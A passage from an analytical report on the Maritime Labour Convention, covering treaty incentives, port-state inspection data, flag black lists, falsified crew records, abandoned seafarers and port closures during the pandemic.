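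Barrett's *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* (2002) uses the example of catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust and need unleaded petrol. Carmakers fitted them because they wanted to sell in the leading markets, and the cost fell as production grew. Petrol stations near a border stocked unleaded fuel for visiting drivers, which made it cheaper for their own country to require converters too. Trade rules also allowed each country to keep out cars that did not comply, because it could apply the same standard to domestic and imported cars.

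Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, call this kind of situation a tipping game, in which every player wants to contribute if enough others do. In a prisoners' dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, even though all would gain if everyone contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg let groups choose which game to play. Groups did significantly better in the tipping game, but many repeatedly chose the prisoners' dilemma, which offered a higher payoff if everyone cooperated. Negotiators may make the same mistake by choosing an ambitious treaty they cannot enforce instead of a modest, enforceable one.

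Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, sets out how a treaty could use a tipping point. His example is a switch to a clean technology that gets cheaper as more countries adopt it:

1. Each country decides whether to join the treaty.
2. The members decide together whether to switch.
3. Each non-member decides whether to switch on its own.

In the last step of the model, non-members switch if enough countries have already switched to reach the tipping point. Members therefore switch only if there are enough of them to reach it. A country that stays out would end up switching anyway, so it gains nothing by refusing to join. As a result, every country in the model joins and switches.

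The Maritime Labour Convention would not bind any country until many had ratified it, so a registry could promise to raise its standards without having to do so alone.

The convention's condition for entry into force counted tonnage by flag, but a shipowner's incentive to comply depends on how many port calls are in countries that enforce the rules. Liberia and the Marshall Islands brought enormous fleets into the convention but few of the ports where those fleets trade, while European countries and Singapore brought less tonnage per country but much busier ports. The largest open registries could therefore satisfy the tonnage condition, but they could not pressure shipowners to comply by themselves. That pressure came from countries with valuable cargo, some of which had been inspecting ships long before 2006.

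The convention covers 96% of shipping tonnage, but that figure does not measure how often ships are inspected under it when they call at port. Some members inspect few ships, and some important trading countries are not members.

### American ships and voluntary certificates

The United States is the most prominent country outside the convention. On 30 July 2013, three weeks before the convention took effect, the US Coast Guard warned American owners in *Guidance Implementing the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* that Article V(7), the equal-treatment clause, would apply to their ships abroad. A ship that could not demonstrate compliance might be detained in a member's port.

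The Coast Guard could not require American ships to meet the convention, because the United States had not ratified it. Instead it created a voluntary inspection programme. An owner can ask for a Statement of Voluntary Compliance, which covers the 14 subjects that member states then had to certify and closely follows the format of the convention's own certificate. The first part of the accompanying declaration lists the relevant American laws and other measures, and in the second part the owner explains how the ship will comply with them. Private classification societies carry out most of the inspections.

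The circular recommends that smaller ships on international voyages also prepare a declaration. Ships that stay on American inland waters or the Great Lakes are exempt. The Coast Guard told its inspectors to concentrate on ships that regularly visit members' ports.

The US programme is good evidence that the threat of port inspections matters. The United States had no treaty obligation and was not seeking credit for ratifying, so the programme's main purpose was to keep American ships moving through foreign ports. It was still running in September 2017, when the US Coast Guard (2017) updated its forms without adding new requirements for owners.

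It is weaker evidence that port inspections improved conditions on American ships. The statement certifies that a ship meets American laws and other measures the United States considers equivalent to the convention, so an owner who already obeyed those laws may have needed to change little except the paperwork. The statement also does not guarantee a shorter inspection abroad, and the Coast Guard tells owners to be ready for a longer one.

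American ports are also a gap in enforcement. The Coast Guard inspects foreign ships for safety, but according to its circular, it cannot enforce the labour convention against them while the United States has not ratified it. An owner deciding whether to comply therefore faces no enforcement of the convention at Houston, even if the ship flies a member's flag.

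## What port inspections have found since 2013

Port inspectors began to enforce the convention in August 2013, and the regional agreements publish totals of their findings every year. These totals are the largest body of evidence on how well ships comply with the convention, but they include only the breaches that inspectors noticed.

### Seven regions, 2010 to 2017

Fotteler and colleagues used the annual reports of seven of the nine regional agreements, or MoUs, to look for an effect of the convention. They left out the Gulf agreement, none of whose members had ratified the convention, and the Black Sea agreement, whose members had little tonnage. For each region and year, they calculated the share of all deficiencies that concerned working and living conditions. They counted breaches of the old Convention No. 147 together with breaches of the 2006 convention, because some countries still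 applied the old rules. They expected labour deficiencies to rise after 2013, as inspectors began to apply the convention, and then to fall as owners improved conditions.

Labour's mean share of deficiencies rose from 8.48% in 2010 to 11.71% in 2017, but the expected later fall did not appear. The share averaged 15.20% in the Paris region, 13.48% in the Mediterranean, 11.68% in the Indian Ocean and only 6.82% in the Tokyo region. In the Mediterranean it jumped from 6.6% to 15.5% between 2011 and 2012, before the convention was in force, so something else must have caused that increase. Fotteler and colleagues concluded that the figures did not show a clear effect. They had no comparison group of similar ports without the convention, so even a clearer pattern would have been weak evidence that the convention caused it.

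The labour share can also rise without inspectors finding more labour problems, if total deficiencies fall. For example, if the total falls from 1,000 to 700 and labour deficiencies fall from 85 to 82, the labour share rises from 8.5% to 11.7%. Totals fell in six of the seven regions, including by 37% in the Paris region and 19% in the Tokyo region.

In Europe, total deficiencies fell by 37%, partly because the Paris authorities cut inspections from 24,058 in 2010 to about 18,000 annually later in the decade. Deficiencies per inspection fell by roughly 15%, so Fotteler and colleagues overstated the improvement when they took the falling totals as a sign that ships were getting better. The improvement has since reversed. Paris inspectors recorded about 2.2 deficiencies per inspection in 2019 and 3.1 in 2025.

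### Worse ships or closer inspection

The number of recorded breaches depends on how many ships inspectors visit, how many of those ships have the problem, and how often inspectors notice it. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 ships, 200 of which underpay their crews, and discover one case in five. They record 40 breaches. The next year, only 150 of the 1,000 ships they visit underpay, but the inspectors have had training on payrolls and discover two cases in five. They record 60 breaches, 50% more than the year before, although 25% fewer ships underpay.

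Conversely, an authority that cuts its inspections short will record fewer deficiencies, and its region will seem to have improved. To distinguish changes in inspection from changes in the ships, researchers need a period when inspectors changed what they looked for while the ships stayed much the same. The Paris authorities have created two such periods by running special campaigns on the labour convention.

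### The 2016 campaign

In a concentrated inspection campaign, officers add a fixed questionnaire to their normal inspections for three months. They ask the same questions whatever the ship's type or age, so the answers are easier to compare than ordinary inspection records, which depend more on what each officer decides to check.

From September to November 2016, Paris MoU inspectors completed 3,674 questionnaires and detained 42 ships (1.1%) for problems the questionnaire covered, according to the Paris MoU's *Report of the 2016 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on Maritime Labour Convention*. The most common problem, found on 240 ships (6.5%), was contracts that lacked details the convention requires, such as how wages are calculated or the seafarer's right to repatriation. On 184 ships (5.0%), some of the crew had no copy of the complaint procedure, and on 91 (2.5%), some had not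 received monthly accounts of their pay. Only three ships lacked a person with the required medical training.

Inspectors found fewer wage problems than faulty contracts, but about a quarter of the wage problems led to detention, compared with about 6% of the faulty contracts. In most of the wage cases, the owner had paid late, paid only part of the wages or paid nothing.

Officers had to answer whether the ship kept sailors under 18 away from dangerous work. Of the 299 yes-or-no answers, 76 (25%) were "no", but this result is probably a mistake. Officers marked the question as not applicable 3,375 times and recorded only two deficiencies on minimum age in the whole campaign, although their instructions required a deficiency for every "no". Many of those who answered "no" may have meant that the ship had no sailors under 18.

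The detentions were concentrated among old cargo ships. General cargo ships accounted for 31 of the 42. Officers detained 7.2% of ships over 35 years old on these grounds, compared with 0.2% of ships up to five years old.

### The 2024 campaign on wages and contracts

The Paris and Tokyo MoUs ran a joint campaign on pay and contracts from September to November 2024. In the Paris region, officers completed 3,863 questionnaires and detained 30 ships, or 0.78%, over matters the campaign covered, according to the Paris MoU's *Report of the 2024 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on Crew wages*. The table gives the failures on each question. Its two columns do not overlap, because officers who detained a ship over a question recorded the detention instead of a "no".

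| Question | Answered "no" | Detained |
|---|---|---|
| Do sailors have a contract signed by both sides? | 72 | 6 |
| Can they look up their employment conditions on board? | 103 | 0 |
| Are standard contracts and the relevant parts of union agreements available in English? | 37 | 0 |
| Does the contract include everything the convention requires? | 107 | 4 |
| Do the details in it comply with the convention? | 62 | 1 |
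| Does the owner pay wages at least monthly? | 10 | 4 |
| Do sailors receive monthly accounts of their pay? | 27 | 3 |
| Do wages match the contract or union agreement? | 65 | 2 |
| Do deductions from pay comply with the convention? | 14 | 1 |
| Is there proof of cover for death and long-term disability? | 23 | 2 |
| Is there proof of cover for the journey home? | 25 | 2 |

Most of the failures concerned paperwork, and only 14 ships failed to pay monthly. But on 67 ships the pay did not match what the owner had agreed to, so a crew could be paid every month and still be underpaid. Officers detained four of the 14 ships that paid late and only two of the 67 that paid the wrong amount. Some of the discrepancies may have been small enough to correct before the ship sailed, but an owner who wants to save on wages evidently runs less risk of detention by paying slightly too little than by paying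 late.

In both the 2016 and 2024 campaigns, officers asked almost the same question about whether ships gave sailors monthly accounts. The share of ships that failed to do so fell from 2.5% to 0.8%. This is better evidence of improvement than the yearly totals, because officers asked the question on nearly every ship both times. However, the question covers only a document, and the authorities usually publish the questions before a campaign begins, which gives owners time to put their papers in order.

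The 2024 campaign also shows fairly clearly that deficiency counts can rise because officers check more. Officers recorded 317 deficiencies concerning contracts in those three months, up from 139 in the same months of 2023. Deficiencies concerning wages rose from 23 to 82, and those concerning collective agreements from 7 to 79. The treatment of crews can hardly have worsened that much in a year. The Paris MoU suggests that one cause is that an ordinary initial inspection does not require officers to verify that contracts comply, whereas the campaign required them to ask.

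Annual contract deficiencies rose from 624 in 2023 to 756 in 2024, then fell to 664 in 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some owners may have corrected their contracts, but officers had also turned their attention to ballast water, the subject of the 2025 campaign. Deficiencies in that area rose by 65% in the Paris region.

### Inspections, detentions and bans in 2025

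In 2025 the Paris authorities carried out 16,474 inspections and ordered 688 detentions and 19 bans. The Tokyo authorities carried out 35,546 inspections, the most in their history, and ordered 1,255 detentions, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. About 30,000 different ships called in the Tokyo region that year, and officers inspected two-thirds of them at least once.

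| Year | Paris inspections | Paris detentions | Paris rate | Tokyo inspections | Tokyo detentions | Tokyo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17,918 | 536 | 2.99% | 31,372 | 983 | 3.13% |
| 2021 | 15,402 | 538 | 3.49% | 22,732 | 526 | 2.31% |
| 2023 | 16,779 | 647 | 3.86% | 30,887 | 1,334 | 4.32% |
| 2024 | 16,509 | 666 | 4.03% | 32,054 | 1,189 | 3.71% |
| 2025 | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.53% |

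Detentions in the Tokyo region more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, but 2021 is a misleading starting point because the pandemic had reduced inspections. At the 2021 detention rate, officers would have detained ships about 820 times in 2025, so roughly 300 of the 729 additional detentions came from more inspections and the rest from a higher detention rate. The rate peaked in 2023 and has fallen since, and in 2025 it was slightly lower than in 2015.

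The rise in the Paris rate is more worrying because the number of inspections has stayed fairly steady. The Paris MoU says that no single type of deficiency explains the increase, and treats it as a possible sign of falling standards. Stricter officers could also produce the same pattern.

Differences between Asian ports suggest that inspectors' strictness can greatly affect detention rates. China ordered 689 of the Tokyo region's detentions, more than half, and detained ships in 6.96% of its inspections. Vietnam carried out 3,076 inspections and ordered three detentions, a rate of 0.10%. The ships inspected in the two countries had similar risk profiles, with the Tokyo MOU's risk system classing 49% of those in China and 44% of those in Vietnam as high-risk. Yet Chinese officers found at least one deficiency in 95% of inspections and Vietnamese officers in 40%. Some of the gap may come from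 the types of ship that visit each country, but a seventyfold difference in detention rates must largely reflect the inspectors. Singapore's detention rate was even higher than China's, at 8.52%, but this was because it carried out only 528 inspections and aimed nearly nine in ten of them at high-risk ships.

Labour problems make up a larger share of recorded deficiencies than they used to. About 21% of the deficiencies that Paris MOU officers recorded in 2025 concerned the labour convention. Payoyo found that about 8% fell under Convention No. 147 from 1982 to 1992, though the categories were somewhat different. But half of the 2025 labour deficiencies fell under Title 4, on health, medical care and welfare, and another third under Title 3, on cabins and food. Title 2, which covers contracts, pay and hours, accounted for only 2.4% of all deficiencies. In the Tokyo MOU region, working and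 living conditions made up 10% of deficiencies.

Inspectors still detain ships mostly for safety reasons. The ten most common grounds for detention in the Tokyo region included problems with fire pumps, lifeboats and safety management, and none concerned pay or living conditions. A rise in total detentions is therefore weak evidence of how owners treat their crews.

Bans are rare. The Paris authorities imposed 45 from 2023 to 2025, 33 of them on ships they had detained repeatedly. Another 11 were on ships that were allowed to sail to a repair yard but never arrived, and one was on a ship that left port despite a detention order. Panama's ships received seven bans and Cameroon's six, although Paris officers inspected Panamanian ships more than 40 times as often.

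### How the Paris MoU ranks flags

The Paris MoU compares flags by counting their detentions over three years, and puts each flag that had at least 30 inspections on a white, grey or black list. The method allows for chance because a simple ranking by detention rate would be unfair to small registers. A few unlucky visits could give a flag with only 30 inspections a very high rate.

The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets the acceptable detention rate at 7%. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed this limit, where N is the number of inspections:

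0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

The first term is the number of detentions to expect if each inspection has a 7% chance of ending in one. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number would typically differ from that by chance. Multiplying it by 1.645 sets the limit high enough that a flag with a true rate of 7% would exceed it only about 5% of the time. The 0.5 is a small correction for the fact that detentions come in whole numbers. The limit for the white list subtracts the last two terms instead of adding them, so a flag needs a detention rate clearly below 7%. Flags between the limits go on the grey list.

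Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections and 44 detentions from 2023 to 2025, against a limit of 15 detentions. At a detention rate of 7%, the expected number is 0.07 × 138, or 9.66, and the standard deviation is √(138 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 3.00. The limit is the expected number plus 0.5 plus 1.645 standard deviations (4.93), which comes to 15.09 and rounds to 15.

The Paris MoU then measures how bad a black-listed flag is by raising the acceptable rate in steps of three percentage points and repeating the calculation. Each step the flag still fails adds one to its "excess factor". Cameroon has the highest factor, 7.14. It would still be on the black list at an acceptable rate of 25%, where its limit would be 43, and would come off it only at 28%.

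The lists matter to registries because a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit. Low-risk ships are inspected less often. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027, and the Tokyo MOU intends to adopt a matching one in January 2028.

### Where the big open registries stand

The five largest open registries are all on the Paris MoU white list that took effect in July 2026. The table compares them with some other flags.

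| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
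| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Vietnam | 44 | 9 | 20.5% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

A flag can have a worse detention rate than average and still be on the white list, because the formula treats 7% as acceptable and the actual rate in the region is about 4%. Panama and Liberia were both in this position in 2025. South Korea has a lower rate than either but is on the grey list, because 219 inspections are too few to rule out chance. Panama was on the grey list during the 2024 campaign, and 32 more detentions over the three years would have put it back there.

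From 2023 to 2025, the five big open registries accounted for 45% of Paris MoU inspections and 46% of detentions, so their ships were about as likely to be detained as the average inspected ship. The ten black-listed flags accounted for 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions. The big five's detention rate was 4.1%, far lower than that of the black-listed flags but somewhat higher than the 2.7% rate for all remaining flags combined.

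Open registries do not necessarily have bad ships. Malta and the Bahamas do about as well as Britain. The black-listed flags include open registries such as Palau and Comoros, but also Vietnam, whose register mainly serves its own shipowners. How a country runs its register seems to matter more than whether it accepts foreigners. The lists do not measure labour conditions separately. The 2024 campaign gives some idea of these conditions, and the Paris MoU could see no trend by flag in the results, but it compared raw numbers. Officers recorded six grounds for detention on Tanzanian ships and five on Liberian ships, and in 2025 they inspected ships under Liberia's flag about 26 times as often as ships under Tanzania's. Allowing for that difference, black-listed Tanzania did far worse. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the safety record.

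A flag's record depends partly on where its ships trade. Chinese-flagged ships had a detention rate of only 0.43% in the Tokyo region in 2025. They may well be good ships, but Chinese officers order most of the region's detentions and carry out port-state inspections only on foreign ships.

### Records that look right

Inspectors learn about working hours mainly from the crew's own records. If the master tells an exhausted sailor to write down ten hours of rest, the record will satisfy the convention. Inspectors have little reason to check further when everything looks normal.

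On 29 October 2026, inspectors from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) boarded the bulk carrier Wooyang Venus in Newcastle after a complaint under the convention. They found records of work and rest that had been falsified to hide excessive hours, and AMSA banned the ship from Australian ports for 90 days. The ship was 21 years old and under South Korean management, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australia Bans Bulker After Finding Falsified Crew Work Records* (2026). It flew the Marshall Islands flag, which is well within the Paris white list.

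AMSA had detained the ship twice before. Schuler (2026) reports in *Australia Bans Bulk Carrier Over Repeated Falsification of Crew Rest Records* that in December 2023 inspectors followed up a complaint from the ITF and found poor food, false records of hours and evidence that the master had assaulted a sailor. The operator submitted a plan that included sending crew home, improving the food and training people in the rules on rest. In August 2026 inspectors found that the ship was again not recording or monitoring hours properly, so detention and the plan had evidently not changed how the company ran the ship. A 90-day ban is a heavier penalty, though the ship left for Korea and could keep working elsewhere.

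False documents can also hide problems with pay. In August 2023 the ITF complained to AMSA about wages, hours and provisions on another ship. Inspectors found that someone had forged the sailors' signatures on their contracts, and that the sailors were under pressure to sign new ones for less money. AMSA held the ship until the owner had paid about A$76,890 in wages, then banned it for a year. An officer who looked only at that ship's contracts could have answered "yes" to the 2024 campaign's question about whether both sides had signed.

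AMSA also acted on a complaint that the crew of the Ocean Bright, a Liberian-flagged bulk carrier, had gone two months without pay. It found that the owner owed eight sailors US$46,334 and banned the ship for six months. Inspectors do not always need such a complaint to look closely at pay. In April 2026, AMSA inspected another Liberian-flagged ship, the FPMC B Forever, and found that the company had underpaid the crew by almost A$15,000 and charged them for drinking water (AMSA 2026). It was the third ship in less than two months that AMSA had banned for underpaying its crew.

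These cases are good evidence that inspectors can uncover false records and recover money for sailors. They also suggest that the failure rates in the European campaigns are too low, because a ship with convincing papers and a frightened crew would have passed. They don't show by how much, since Australia publicises its worst cases and most of these came to light because someone complained. The same falsification might have gone unnoticed on a ship where nobody dared to complain.

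### What seafarers report

Surveys can catch problems that inspectors miss, because sailors know how long they really work. In 2018, Fotteler, Jensen and Andrioti published a pilot survey of seafarers' views on the convention. Fotteler and colleagues later summarised it as showing that the convention had radically increased paperwork for many sailors but had not dealt adequately with crew numbers, working hours, food or recreation. The Mission to Seafarers, a charity, publishes a quarterly Seafarers Happiness Index. By 2020, its respondents' main complaints were similar, and also included unpaid wages and bans on going ashore.

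The pilot survey was small, and asking people whether a rule improved their lives is much less reliable than measuring conditions before and after. Sailors with a grievance may also be more willing to answer. But the complaints about rest are consistent with the Australian cases, and sailors on very different ships are unlikely to have all invented the same problem.

The surveys and the campaigns seem to disagree most about wages, since Paris officers found that more than 99% of ships paid monthly. Both can be right, because even if only 0.4% of the world's roughly 115,000 ships paid late, that would be more than 400 ships and several thousand sailors. The share of ships paying late is probably higher where inspections are weaker than in Europe.

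Some of the discontent also concerns conditions that the convention allows, such as a 91-hour week. A sailor can therefore be exhausted even when the ship's records are accurate and an inspector finds nothing wrong in them.

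## Abandoned crews and closed ports, 2014 to 2026

Detaining a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back. An owner who has given up on the ship loses little more when a port detains it, while the crew may be stuck aboard without pay.

An old cargo ship might be worth $400,000 after repairs. If the repairs an inspector has ordered would cost $250,000, and the owner also owes $90,000 in wages and $150,000 for fuel and port fees, keeping the ship would cost $490,000, more than it would be worth. If the ship is the only asset of a separate company, as is common, the owner can abandon it and lose nothing else. Each extra day of detention adds port fees to the debt and makes abandonment more attractive.

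The sailors often cannot leave the ship. They may have no visa to go ashore and no money for a flight, and the port may require some of them to stay to keep the ship safe. The ship may also be the only asset they can claim against. They can ask a court to arrest it, which, unlike detention, allows the court to sell the ship and pay its creditors. Wages are usually among the first debts paid, so a sale at $400,000 would probably cover the $90,000. But a sale can take many months, and sailors may fear that they will never be paid if they leave.

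### What counts as abandonment

Under the convention, an owner has abandoned a sailor by doing any one of these things:

- failing to cover the cost of the sailor's journey home
- leaving the sailor without necessary maintenance and support, such as food, water and medical care
- otherwise cutting ties with the sailor, which includes not paying wages for at least two months

The last test is broad enough to cover an owner who still runs the ship and keeps promising to pay but is two months behind on wages. Abandonment cases therefore range from wages that are eventually paid late to crews left for most of a year on a ship without power.

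The original 2006 text already required owners to pay for sailors' journeys home. If the owner failed to do so, the flag state had to arrange the journey. If the flag state also failed, the port state or the sailor's own country could arrange it and recover the cost from the flag state, but neither had to. The text did not require anyone else to cover wages the owner had left unpaid.

### The guarantee added in 2014

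Amendments approved in 2014 and in force since 18 January 2017 require flag states to make sure shipowners have insurance or another financial guarantee that covers abandoned crews. The guarantee can also be a national fund or social security scheme, but most owners use a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners. Ships that need a labour certificate must carry proof of the guarantee and display it where the crew can read it.

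The guarantee pays for up to four months of outstanding wages and entitlements, the journey home, and essentials such as food, drinking water, fuel and medical care until the sailor arrives. A sailor on $1,500 a month who has gone seven months without pay is owed $10,500 and can collect $6,000 from the guarantee. The other $4,500 has to come from the owner or from a sale of the ship. A second guarantee, added at the same time, covers death and long-term disability.

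To claim, the sailor or a representative, such as a union inspector, writes to the insurer named on the certificate with evidence of the abandonment. The insurer must help promptly and can then try to recover what it spends from the owner. It must give the flag state at least 30 days' notice before cancelling the cover early.

Requiring shipowners to carry insurance against abandonment is a sensible answer to the weakness of detention, because the crew's money no longer depends on what the ship is worth or whether the owner wants it back. It also gives insurers a reason to check an owner's finances before offering cover.

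In practice, crews can struggle to collect on this insurance. The ITF (2026) describes four Indian sailors on the Eleen Armonia, off Nigeria, who had received no pay since June 2025. One of them told the union that the insurer offered in December to help them leave, then said it was waiting for the company's permission. If this account is accurate, the insurer let the owner delay a payment that crews are supposed to be able to claim directly.

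Other crews never claim on the ship's insurance. Eleven people on the Comoros-flagged Mister Yunis, in the Turkish port of Tuzla, were owed five months' wages in 2025 and had not applied to an insurer, according to the Abandoned Seafarers case record *Mister Yunis abandoned in Tuzla, Türkiye (2025)*. The ITF says it paid for the Indian crew to go home and that they left without their wages. The master and the Indian authorities say everyone has been paid. The ITF lists the case as disputed.

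Many abandoned ships also lack a valid guarantee, the main remedy added to the convention in 2014. The IMO's legal committee heard that 185 of the 409 cases reported in 2025, or 45%, involved ships without one, according to the Nautilus Federation's *IMO Legal Committee to tackle criminalisation* (2026). The share in 2024 was similar, at 144 of 310 cases, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025). These figures may understate how well the guarantee works, because a crew whose insurer pays quickly may never appear in the statistics.

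### A suspect certificate in Las Palmas

On 23 May 2026 a sailor on the Lady Mina, a Turkish-owned cargo ship in Las Palmas, asked the local ITF inspector for help getting home. The sailor had been on board for more than 13 months, while the convention's default limit is 11. The inspector found that the chief engineer had not been paid since January, and reported the ship to the Spanish maritime authority, which detained it.

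Officials then discovered that the ship lacked required safety certificates. Its proof of the abandonment guarantee "appears to be fraudulent", according to the ITF's 9 July press release, *Abandoned and unpaid*. After several days of negotiation, the owner sent two sailors home with full pay and supplied food and water. Six others were still aboard weeks later and were owed $68,000. Volunteers from a seafarers' charity were bringing them food, and the union was helping them seek the ship's arrest.

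Spain met its obligations as a port state under the convention, and the detention probably helped to get two people home, but the owner still did not pay the rest. A convincing forgery can also pass an inspection limited to the ship's documents, unless the officer contacts the insurer. The owner had previously left a crew of the same ship unpaid for five months in the Algerian port of Djen Djen, and that case was reported to an international database in December 2024.

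### Who reports abandoned crews

The ILO and the IMO have kept that database jointly since 2004. In March 2026 Simic, Hess and colleagues, in *Abandoned at Sea and Stranded in Port*, analysed its entries for 2019 to 2024. They counted 854 cases involving 12,437 sailors, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 795. The larger number matches the paper's breakdown of who reported the cases:

| Reported by | Cases |
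|---|---|
| ITF | 802 |
| Flag states | 29 |
| International Chamber of Shipping | 14 |
| Other non-governmental organisations | 8 |
| IMO | 1 |
| Port states | 0 |
| Sailors' home countries | 0 |

The ITF reported about 94% of the cases. Port states reported none in six years, although they are entitled to report and the ships were in or near their ports. Some port officials may have left the filing to the union or dealt directly with the flag state, but the lack of any reports suggests that port authorities do not see finding abandoned crews as their job.

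About 75% of the cases were on ships under flags of convenience. The ITF estimates that around 30% of merchant ships fly such flags, which would make abandonment about seven times as common on them as on other ships. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the ITF draws up the list of flags of convenience, inspects ships under those flags most closely and files nearly all the reports. The rest of the world fleet also includes many ships that never leave home waters and rarely strand a foreign crew.

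Among these flags, Panama had the most cases, 160, but it also had more than 8,600 ships. Togo, Cameroon, Tanzania, Comoros and Palau had the most cases relative to the size of their registers, and four of those five are on the current Paris black list. ITF inspectors told Simic and colleagues that some registries strike a ship off when its owner abandons the crew, which leaves the sailors without a flag state to turn to.

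Ratification did not prevent this. Of the eight flags with more than 30 cases each, six belonged to countries that had joined the convention.

Ports in the United Arab Emirates had the most cases, 131, followed by Turkey with 59, Iran with 51, Egypt with 50 and Saudi Arabia with 38. All of these countries except Iran were outside the convention. Simic and colleagues blame the concentration in the Middle East mainly on the failure to ratify. This may be part of the reason, since a port outside the convention has no duty under it to help a stranded crew. But Iran has many cases despite being a member, and a port's total also depends on how many old, cheaply run ships trade there. Turkey has three ITF inspectors, which probably helps crews but also brings more cases to light.

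A government outside the convention can still choose to help abandoned crews. Turkey's government eventually stepped in to free four Indian sailors who had spent ten months on a decrepit ship off the Turkish coast, according to The Maritime Executive's *Four Indian Seafarers Rescued from Abandoned Ship After 10 Months*.

### Worse owners or better reporting

The ITF's yearly figures show a steep rise.

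| Year | Ships | Sailors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 42 | not available |
| 2020 | 85 | not available |
| 2021 | 95 | not available |
| 2022 | 118 | 1,835 |
| 2023 | 132 | 1,983 |
| 2024 | 312 | 4,726 |
| 2025 | 410 | 6,223 |

Owners owed the sailors abandoned in 2025 $25.8 million, or about $4,100 each. The union had recovered $16.5 million of this. At the start of 2026, it counted 163 cases as resolved, 176 as unresolved and 67 as disputed.

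The count of abandoned ships is actually a count of cases. The Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO* reports 409 cases on 364 ships in 2025, so some ships had more than one case that year. Other counts differ slightly. Simic and colleagues, for example, found 53 cases in 2019 and 323 in 2024, an equally steep rise.

The ITF files almost all the reports, so the total depends heavily on how actively it looks for cases. Simic and colleagues say that the ITF has become better at detecting cases, and that its inspectors could board ships freely again once pandemic restrictions ended in 2023. Sailors may also have learned that they can report a case after two months without pay.

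But better access cannot easily explain why cases more than doubled in 2024 and rose by another 31% in 2025, after most restrictions had gone. A larger inspectorate is also an unlikely cause, because the ITF had about 130 inspectors in 2025, fewer than the 140 or more it has claimed elsewhere. The average number of sailors per case has stayed at about 15 since 2022. It would probably have fallen if the union had started to record many small cases it used to miss, such as a few people left on a small ship.

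Abandonment has therefore probably become more common since 2019, though by less than the tenfold rise in recorded cases. Nobody has a separate measure to confirm this. The IMO's legal committee set up a task force in 2024 to update or rebuild the database, and the World Maritime University began a study of abandonment in May 2026, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *WMU Launches Seafarer Abandonment Research Project* (2026). The database had received another 103 cases by the committee's meeting in April 2026, close to the pace of 2025.

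Indians were the largest group of abandoned sailors in 2025. In September that year, India's shipping directorate named 86 ships linked to repeated abandonment and told recruitment agencies to stop supplying Indian crew to them. Agencies that disobey may lose their licences. Because the measure restricts the supply of crew, it affects owners wherever their ships trade, although they can still hire sailors from other countries.

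### Ports that would not let crews leave

In 2020, countries closed their borders or restricted travel to slow the spread of COVID-19. Ports stayed open for cargo, but many governments kept foreign sailors on board by refusing to let them land to catch a flight home or to let their replacements through to the ship.

By late 2020 about 400,000 sailors were stranded on ships, according to an ITF estimate, and a similar number were waiting at home, unable to replace them and earn a living. Many had worked past the end of their contracts and beyond the 11-month limit. Governments refused medical care ashore to hundreds, and several died as a result. Arnette notes that some charterers, the companies that hire ships to carry cargo, wanted to avoid detours and delays, so they wrote clauses into their contracts forbidding or discouraging crew changes.

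The ITF and the International Chamber of Shipping, usually opponents, both complained to the ILO that every country in the convention had broken it. The ILO's committee of experts, which reviews how countries apply ILO treaties, largely agreed. Its *General observation on matters arising from the application of the Maritime Labour Convention* (2020) found that members "as a whole" had failed in their duty under Article I(2) to cooperate in enforcing the convention.

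Some governments pleaded *force majeure*, which excuses a state from an obligation when an unforeseeable event makes compliance impossible, not just difficult or expensive. The committee accepted that this might have applied at the start of the pandemic, but after more than ten months governments had had time to find safe ways of changing crews. The convention has no clause that suspends it in an emergency. The committee also warned that leaving sailors no option but to keep working could amount to forced labour.

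The experts considered a crew that had served more than 11 months a clear hazard because of fatigue, so in their view a port inspector must detain the ship. The obvious solution is to change the crew, but the same country's border officials might be forbidding that. The committee noted that ships had sometimes been detained because of failures by states. An owner could then lose money for breaking a rule that the port's own government had made impossible to keep.

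According to Arnette, at least 65 countries eventually designated sailors as key workers, a status meant to ease their travel. But the ITF and the shipowners complained again in October 2021, and the experts replied that their 2020 observation still applied "in its entirety" (ILO, 2022).

### Enforcement and the port's own interests

Ports usually enforce the convention at little cost to themselves. When an inspector orders an owner to repair the galley, the owner pays.

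In 2020, a port state that admitted foreign sailors had to organise tests, quarantine and transport, and accept some risk to public health. The benefit went mainly to foreigners who could not vote there. Each government could also keep receiving food and medicine by sea while it waited for others to take the sailors, so nothing forced it to act quickly. Port states have similar motives on a smaller scale when a crew is abandoned, since whichever country takes responsibility may have to pay to feed the crew and fly it home.

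The convention has no penalty for a port state that behaves this way. Ports can detain ships, but the committee of experts can only criticise a port state publicly and ask it to improve. A determined group of member states could have opened their borders to one another's sailors, but each would still have had to trust the others' tests and quarantine.

The failure during the pandemic went well beyond a few negligent registries. It included rich countries with well-trained inspectors and good records of holding shipowners to the same convention. Their readiness to enforce it evidently depended in part on the burden falling on someone else. It would still be unfair to judge the whole system by a pandemic, when governments were also restricting their own citizens and many worked hard to arrange crew changes.

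### What the amendments change

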